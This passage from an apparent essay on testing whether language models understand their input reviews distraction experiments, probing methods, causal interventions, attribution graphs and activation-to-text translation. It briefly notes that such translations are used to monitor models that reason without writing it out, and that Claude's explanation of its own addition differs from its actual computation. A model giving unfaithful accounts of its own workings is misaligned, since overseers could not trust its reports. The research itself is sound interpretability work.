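- The sentence had sums threaded through it, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender", and the model had to ignore them.
- The sentence had the same sums in it, and the model had to solve them before answering the question.

The second condition separates the effect of doing arithmetic from that of reading cluttered text. Emura and Sugawara kept only sentence types that a model could handle without sums, and left out trials where it got a sum wrong. They then compared how far accuracy on implausible sentences fell below accuracy on plausible ones:

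**effect of doing the sums = (plausible − implausible) when solving − (plausible − implausible) when ignoring**

For GPT-4o, this effect was significant for most types of sentence. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but much smaller effect, and their accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, got worse at implausible sentences when the clutter was added, and solving the sums generally made no further difference.

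Under load, GPT-4o did worst on sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", which look sensible if one skips the small words and reads "bartender, blend, cocktail". It seems to have relied more on the main words, their order and what usually happens. A tendency to answer "yes" may explain some of the errors, but GPT-4o also wrongly answered "no" more often when "yes" was correct but implausible.

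People may do something similar. In a small trial, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve. Only 14 people met the researchers' criteria, too few for a statistical test.

GPT-4o could work out who blended what when it had nothing else to do, so its mistakes under load don't show that it lacked the ability. They do suggest that its wrong answers depended on what is plausible rather than on what the sentence said, which would make the claim that it understood false for those inputs. Emura and Sugawara attribute the change to limited cognitive resources, much like human working memory. This explanation is less certain, because they can't say why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved differently, and other ways of cluttering the text might give different results.

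### The taxi that lost its place

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to find out why it failed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the models learned to predict the next turn. The best model had trained on random routes, and nearly all its turns were legal.

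Vafa and colleagues didn't consider this good evidence that the model had learned the map. They compared it to a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it has no information about the board.

They therefore collected the model's routes between 6,400 pairs of places and drew the street map that the routes implied. Some streets on the map ran east although the model had labelled them north-west, and others would have had to pass over buildings and other streets. To check whether a few random slips could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The model also performed badly with detours. When they forced it, three quarters of the time, to take the legal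 turn it ranked lowest, it produced valid routes for 51 per cent of rides, compared with 99 per cent without detours. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of ...".

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the same model's activations. When they changed the taxi's position on this internal map, the model usually chose a turn that suited the new position. They traced most of its illegal turns to losing track of where the taxi was. Rides typically began 9 moves from the destination in training, but 32 moves away in the mapping test. Late in a long ride, the signal for the current intersection could weaken. Because the model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, a different one could then become more active, and the model might choose a turn that was legal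 there but not where the taxi was. Such mistakes are not random, which may be why random errors did less damage to the map.

If this diagnosis is right, the model should do better when it gets help with its position. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move:

| Test | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
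| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Accepting the same onward routes after two different routes to one place (maximum 1) | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The model improved on all three tests but still failed more than a quarter of the rides with detours. So Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from its errors that it had no accurate map, although they were right that it was unreliable. A model can have an accurate map and still make errors because it loses track of its position.

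Their inference also seems to have been right about other models. Beckmann and colleagues examined two trained on shortest or near-shortest routes. They could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of the intersections from these models' activations, compared with 99.6 per cent for the model trained on random routes. The two models almost never succeeded when forced to take detours. Their bad routes came from a poor map, while those of the model trained on random routes came mostly from poor tracking. The routes alone didn't show which problem a model had.

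### When is an excuse testable?

If any failure can be blamed on an obstacle, any model can be defended against any test. A claim of hidden competence is only worth considering if it could turn out to be wrong. The person making it should name the obstacle, remove it, and predict beforehand how much the score will rise and on which items. If the score doesn't rise, that explanation has failed, and anyone who proposes another obstacle needs to test it the same way.

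Researchers disagree about what language models' mistakes on letter puzzles show. In one such puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Models solved many of these puzzles but did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. If counting is the obstacle, models with such a tool should do about as well on the rearranged alphabet as on the ordinary one.

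Any help given to the model must not replace the ability being tested. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position, they gave the taxi model the information it had been losing. The improvement shows that the model could use its map when given its correct position, but not that it could keep track of its position unaided on a long ride.

An easier format can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of the questions about a text correctly in its own words and 75 per cent when it can choose from a list. Without the text, it scores 5 per cent in its own words and 60 per cent from the list. Having the text therefore gains it 35 of the 95 points it missed without the text when answering freely, and 15 of the 40 it missed with the list. Both gains are about 37 per cent, so the higher score with the list is no evidence that the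 model understood more of the text than it could put into words.

The tester who used the menu sentence can let the model answer in words instead of numbers. If the numbers were the only problem, the model should answer "the hostess" for the original sentence and "John" for "John gave the hostess a menu". If it answers "John" both times, the numbers were not the only problem.

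## If the information can be read off inside the model, did the model use it?

Suppose the model answers "John" to both versions of the menu sentence, in words as well as in numbers. It may never have worked out who gave the menu to whom, or it may have worked this out but not used the result. We can't tell which from its answers, but we might be able to from its activations. Researchers examine these with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations.

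Someone who wanted a probe for who is holding a menu could build it in four steps:

1. Write several thousand short stories, such as "The hostess picked up a menu. She gave it to John." Label each sentence with the person who has the menu at that point, here "hostess" and then "John".
2. Run the model on the stories and save its activations at the end of each sentence.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "John" if the total is above zero. Training changes these weights and leaves the model alone.
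4. Test the probe on new stories, preferably with verbs and objects that were not in the training stories.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used this method on the models BART and T5. Some of their texts described the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions for pouring, mixing and draining them. Others came from a text game in which a player handles objects. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is now empty, though the text doesn't say so. The probes had to recover such facts from the activations for the words that mention each object. (BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations for an early word can reflect later sentences.)

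| Source of the prediction | Beakers right | All beakers in a text right | Game objects right | All objects in a text right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most common final state | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The untrained model has random parameters, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe can recover some of what the text states outright. That makes the untrained model a fairer baseline than guessing. For the beakers, probing it did little better than assuming that nothing changes.

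The probe on T5 must have recovered some of the changes. Assuming no change was right for 62.7 per cent of the beakers, so the instructions changed the other 37.3 per cent. To reach 75.5 per cent, the probe had to get about a third of the changed beakers right (12.8/37.3), even if it got every unchanged one right. It seldom got a whole set of beakers right, though, so T5's record of the situation was at best approximate.

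### Did the probe do the work?

A probe is trained too, so it might learn to work out the property itself from activations that only identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, from 45 categories, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "menu" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these labels, so the probe had to memorise them.

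**selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task**

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3 per cent is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something else. It doesn't show that the information is missing.

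Selectivity has problems of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control score also depends on the activations, because a probe can memorise labels more easily if the activations make each word easy to identify. This matters in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used a trained prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74 per cent on random labels, about 20 points below its score on the real task. It would have been the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

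A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well with the shuffled labels.

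They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another approach is to measure how much training a probe needs. Suppose Ann wants to send Ben the labels for 1,000 sentences, each "hostess" or "John", and Ben already has the activations. Sending the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. But Ann can send some of them, let Ben train a probe on those, and use its predictions to shorten the rest. If the probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, or about 0.07 bits if *p* is 0.95.

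If the activations make the holder easy to read, the probe might reach 0.95 after 100 labels, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. If the probe has to learn a complicated rule and is no better than guessing until it has seen 800 labels, the total is about 815 bits. Both probes may end up equally accurate, but the shorter message shows that the property was easier to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed this measure and tried it on a task from Hewitt and Liang, with a large probe they had found unselective. It reports that description length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require the researcher to tune the probe first.

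### Information that the model doesn't need

A perfectly selective probe would show that the activations contain the information, but the model might still not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference using only MultiNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, it could not help the networks with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks could tell past from present in other sentences with 83 per cent accuracy, the same as a probe on a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

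Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63 per cent for the past-tense network and 64 per cent for the other, both still better than guessing.

They also tried an artificial task, in which the hypothesis followed from the premise if both strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network was small. A network with spare capacity may retain information that is irrelevant to its task.

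### Removing the information

If a model uses some information, removing it should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT's word predictions. BERT's activations for a token are a list of 768 numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe for a property, removed the combinations of numbers ("directions") that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining information. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

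| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Before any information was removed, BERT got 94 per cent of the words right, a high score because the words were visible in its input. Removing information about 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT probably used that information. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, although a probe could identify the starts with 85 per cent accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removal did.

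The main objection to such experiments is that removal also destroys other information. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead of visible ones, both kinds of deletion reduced its accuracy to 4.7 per cent. By the researchers' own standard, that result is no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

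They also checked for other damage by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its last step. Accuracy returned to at least 93 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 per cent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property with the original method. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, two newer and more precise methods.

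A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. Removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's accuracy on hidden words slightly, by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. An earlier layer may already have used the information, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, or BERT may have used a form of it that linear probes can't detect.

Li and colleagues replaced information instead of removing it. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, then drained the first beaker in one text and the second in the other. They ran T5 on the first text, but replaced its activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If these activations recorded what was in the beaker, T5 should now treat both beakers as empty, although only one was drained in each text.

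T5 then wrote the next instruction. After the swap, 75 per cent of its instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the two original texts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this tentative evidence that the model had an approximate representation of the situation. The result is better evidence than any probe score that the model used the information, because the swap changed the output in the predicted way.

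### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Sometimes a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations while the model gives a wrong one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to tell whether a model's answer was correct. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong.

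Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared probes with what a model's output probabilities reveal. They collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, added the correct answer if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge was

***K* = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs**

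One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model was more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in three of these pairs. When asked whether each answer was true, it was more likely to say so of the correct one in five pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

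The probe's *K* was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score from output probabilities across three models (14 per cent higher for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma). For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge they don't express.

The probe might instead have learned to recognise right answers from its own training labels. It can't have learned who makes the B58 that way, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of its training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that the same couple didn't appear in training with the names reversed. But the probe could still have learned a general rule, such as preferring answers that share a word with the question. In the Volvo example, this rule would rank all eight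 pairs correctly, because both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do. It can't easily explain the whole result, though, since the gap also appeared for questions about authors and record labels, where the answer seldom resembles the question.

A probe might also detect that a question is easy, without any information about the particular answer. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly. On standard tests, these did about as well as probes trained on the answering model's own activations. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private information a model has about its own answers.

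Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that once question difficulty was taken into account, activations from early in a model's reasoning did little to improve predictions of which questions it would get right. Those activations could still help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

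Even then, the probe may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model has recalled something about the subject. Wrong answers based on such recall produced activations much like those for correct answers, and standard detection methods missed them. Orgad and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly to tasks that required different skills, usually offering little or no benefit beyond the output probabilities.

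Some of these probes probably found information that the models failed to express, but a probe's ranking of answers isn't enough to show that the model knew the right one. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 47 per cent chance of being correct.

### A model that always said yes

Most of these studies test facts that a model learned in training, while the comprehension claim is about the model's input. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a test closer to that claim. They gave a small Qwen model some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

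Much of this information had reached the model's output scores. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but the difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without a probe by requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "YES". Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. For a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of the output scores. Villuri and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare probes with output scores before saying that a model has hidden knowledge.

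In a partial-input test that removed the premises, the probe's AUC was still 0.82, so much of its success came from the conclusions alone. Negated sentences were especially easy to spot. But when an invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, like "John gave the hostess a menu", the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. There were only 46 such conclusions, but they are the best evidence that the activations reflected the premises.

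When models wrote the answers themselves, there was much weaker evidence that their activations held information missing from the visible text. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, predictions from ten features of the text, such as its length and format, had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the activations.

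The same model made a mistake much like mixing up the numbers in the menu test. When it had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, with the options in a certain order, the AUC of its output scores was 0.03. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them.

### Which claims can a probe support?

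The weakest claim about the menu sentence is that the reply is correct, and checking it doesn't require a probe. A probe can't show that the reply depends on who gave the menu to whom, because it doesn't measure how the output changes with the input. The Qwen model's activations, for example, differed between valid and invalid conclusions, but it always answered "YES", so its answers didn't depend on whether the conclusion followed.

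A probe is most relevant to the claim that internal states carrying this content produced the reply. If the probe is selective, does better than it would on an untrained model, and works on new kinds of sentence, it is evidence that the states carry the content. It doesn't show that they produced the reply, because a network can carry information its task doesn't require, as Ravichander and colleagues' networks did with tense. A probe also can't show that a model understands as a person does.

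A probe can support a stronger conclusion when a tester compares its output with the model's replies on contrast pairs. Suppose both switch from "hostess" to "John" when the roles are reversed, and both stay the same when only the wording changes. Then the reply depends on the content, and the activations carry that content. If the model and the probe also give the wrong name on exactly the same sentences, the reply is more likely to have come from the states that the probe detects.

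The probe could still be detecting one record of the giver while the model uses another to reply. To rule that out, the tester has to change the state that the probe detects and see whether the reply changes to match, as Li and colleagues did with the beakers.

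## Can tracing the computation settle the matter?

Changing a model's activations to see whether the output changes as predicted, as Li and colleagues did with the beakers, is called a causal intervention. A tester could do the same with the menu sentence:

1. Run the model on "John gave the hostess a menu" and save the activations that seem to record who gave what to whom.
2. Run it on "The hostess gave John a menu", and put the saved activations in place of the corresponding ones.
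3. Ask who handed over the menu. If the reply comes from those activations, it should now be "John".

The prediction has to be specific, because damage to almost any part of a model can cause wrong answers. The tester also has to replace as little as possible, since replacing everything would amount to giving the model the other sentence.

This requires some idea of where to look. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for candidates in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how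 much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They dropped the minor contributions, then grouped and labelled the remaining features to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

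Without that last step, the graph would only be a hypothesis about Claude, because it describes the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that two models can give the same outputs by different mechanisms. The intervention reduces this worry because Claude itself answered "Sacramento", but doesn't remove it completely, since the features the researchers changed still came from the replacement model.

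### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a simple version of the doctor's problem. They described to Claude a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and Claude suggested visual disturbances. Its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

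The graph shows an intermediate step between the words in the notes and "visual disturbances", which Claude might have associated directly. Features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, a word that doesn't appear in the notes, and those activated features for other symptoms of the disease. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing diagnosis, were also active.

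The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude. The features for the disease's other symptoms switched off, and Claude's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the competing diagnosis. This is much more informative than a merely worse answer would have been. It is good evidence that, for this input, the suggestion came from an internal state that represented preeclampsia.

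It is less clear whether that state depended on the right parts of the notes. Pregnancy contributed by far the most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the other findings contributed weakly. A rule that any pregnant woman who feels ill has preeclampsia could produce a similar path. A tester could check by changing only the blood pressure, to 110/70. The preeclampsia features should then weaken, and the suggestion might change.

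The case is also a single prompt with textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. Another of their graphs was harder to interpret. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a blocked blood supply to the heart contributed to the suggestion, but the listed symptoms had activated them only weakly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing diagnoses. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

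### Adding one way and explaining another

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, although asking for one is much easier than tracing the computation. Claude explained that it had added 36 and 59 by the school method, but its graph for that sum had two main paths. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other found that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

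Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A false explanation therefore doesn't show that the model failed to use its input. Claude's answer did depend on both numbers, through internal states that carried information about them.

Claude also used those states outside arithmetic problems. The feature for endings of 6 and 9 became active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

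### When a sound circuit loses

A circuit is a set of connected model components that carry out a procedure. A model may contain a good circuit for a task, and even activate it, but still answer on some other basis. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a circuit that evaluates arguments by their logical form. The model was more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" than "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions". Both arguments are valid (assuming that apples exist). The logical circuit handled the second argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to plausibility made the model less likely to accept it.

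A tester therefore has to find out how much a circuit affects the output compared with everything else that is active, because showing that it has some effect is not enough.

### Several circuits for one task

A model may also contain more than one circuit that can perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied a task much like the menu question. GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and it succeeds if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

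| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all the model's connections | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy with only this circuit switched on | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only this circuit switched off | 46% | 46% |

The two circuits share just 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't call a circuit they find *the* mechanism for a task. They still regard such circuits as meaningful because each one affects the output.

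They also argue that the circuits have no indispensable core, but their evidence for this is mixed. The circuits from twenty searches had only 11 connections in common. But if the searches had chosen connections at random, we would expect no connection to appear in all twenty, and these 11 alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers reduced them to three, which still achieved 87 per cent. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 per cent. Searches that had to avoid all three found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good circuits when the researchers treated the two orders of names ("John and Mary" and "Mary and John") as separate tasks.

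It is also uncertain whether GPT-2 normally uses several circuits. The search tries to find a combination that works among an enormous number of possible ones, so it could assemble a solution that the model doesn't ordinarily use, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Switching off circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Circuit B evidently didn't take over, even though it can do the task alone. (The search rewarded circuits whose removal had this effect.)

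### Four conditions for understanding

Queloz and Beckmann build their account of understanding around such complications. They call circuitry "sound" if its internal states correspond to the parts of a subject that matter for the task, and if it uses that correspondence in a way that would reliably give correct answers. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its circuitry meets four conditions:

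| Condition | How a model can fail it |
|---|---|
| Sound circuitry is present | The model never learned a suitable procedure. |
| The input activates it | Llama 3 has arithmetic rules that respond only to certain ranges of numbers. |
| The model applies it correctly | The taxi model had an accurate map but sometimes lost its place on it. |
| It controls the output | Plausibility outweighed the logical circuit's verdict. |

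Judging by the graph and the intervention, Claude's preeclampsia answer meets all four criteria, though the third is somewhat doubtful because pregnancy had a strong influence.

These conditions require more than the comprehension claim does. If a model reads a patient's notes correctly but applies a false belief about the disease, the comprehension claim can still be true. But the circuitry as a whole isn't sound, so Queloz and Beckmann would not say that the model understood the case.

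### Two fallacies

If several mechanisms can do the same task, or only succeed together, some natural arguments against understanding fail. Queloz and Beckmann call one of them the localisation fallacy:

1. In some cases, the model does a task with a sound circuit, C.
2. In other cases, C is idle.
3. So in those other cases, no sound circuitry produced the answers.
4. So the model doesn't understand the subject in those cases, and perhaps not in any.

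The third step follows only if C is the model's only sound circuitry for the task. If a researcher found a circuit in GPT-2 using sentences that begin "John and Mary", and the circuit was inactive on sentences that begin "Mary and John", the researcher could not conclude that the model was guessing, because another sound circuit might have handled those sentences.

They call the other argument the heuristic exclusion fallacy:

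1. The model's answers depend partly on a cheap heuristic, H.
2. H would not be sound if the model used it alone.
3. So the answers don't come from sound circuitry.
4. So they don't show understanding.

Claude's addition is a counterexample. Knowing that a sum is near 92 and ends in 5 is enough to give the exact total, but neither fact is enough alone.

Both arguments are invalid, but their premises can still be evidence. If a circuit explains nearly all of a model's successes but is inactive on a new input, that is a reason to check the answer more carefully. A heuristic can also do harm, as relying on actors' names did in the film reviews. To tell a useful heuristic from a harmful one, the tester can change the input so that the heuristic points to the wrong answer, then see whether the model's other mechanisms correct it.

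### Who decides whether a circuit is sound?

Lindsey and colleagues could recognise that the path through preeclampsia was a good one because doctors already know how the disease relates to its symptoms. When a model gives an unexpected diagnosis for a puzzling patient, there may be no one with that knowledge. Queloz and Beckmann require an independent standard of correctness and an independently justified interpretation of the model's states, both of which someone still has to supply. Judging circuits by their resemblance to human reasoning would wrongly rule out Claude's method of addition, and using only their record of correct answers would bring back the problem of deciding which past cases resemble the new one.

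The definition works best where a subject has exact rules. Queloz and Beckmann describe 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses both for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. Anyone can check that this procedure is right for every month. Medicine has few procedures like that, so a trace is more likely to show the doctor that the model's reasoning is plausible than to show that it is correct. She can still use the trace to see which of her notes affected the diagnosis, and disregard a diagnosis that rests on an irrelevant note.

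Most of the detailed findings also come from models much smaller than the current leading ones. Queloz and Beckmann reply that small models show what is possible, and that larger models tend to learn general procedures at least as well. They add that researchers can assess how a model does one type of task without reconstructing all of it. Their reply makes it plausible that larger models contain sound circuitry, but the doctor needs to know whether her model used such circuitry on her patient's case, and tracing may not show her that if it works for only some prompts.

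### Translating activations into text

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, first author on the diagnosis study, wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. The need for such tools is growing, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

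Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic about the older aim. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, they could study a model directly, without needing a replacement.

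Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the translation works. One copy of the model receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, as measured by

**share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)**

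Perfect reconstructions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

These scores don't show that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, as a house number identifies a house without describing it. Reconstruction is thus a proxy task too, since a description could score well on it without being true.

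### Checking a translation

The easiest check is to compare the translation with the text the model was reading. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, did this for four translators that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the translations' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one example, from a translator for the model Qwen, the text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart. The translation was also about a man's real name, but the names in it were invented.

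Such translations can still be informative. A separate model given only the translation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true of the model. For example, a plan for the next line of a poem would not appear in the text so far. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own translators, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved.

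They also tested whether translations capture more than the topic, using similar texts with different answers. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" are an example. The measure was

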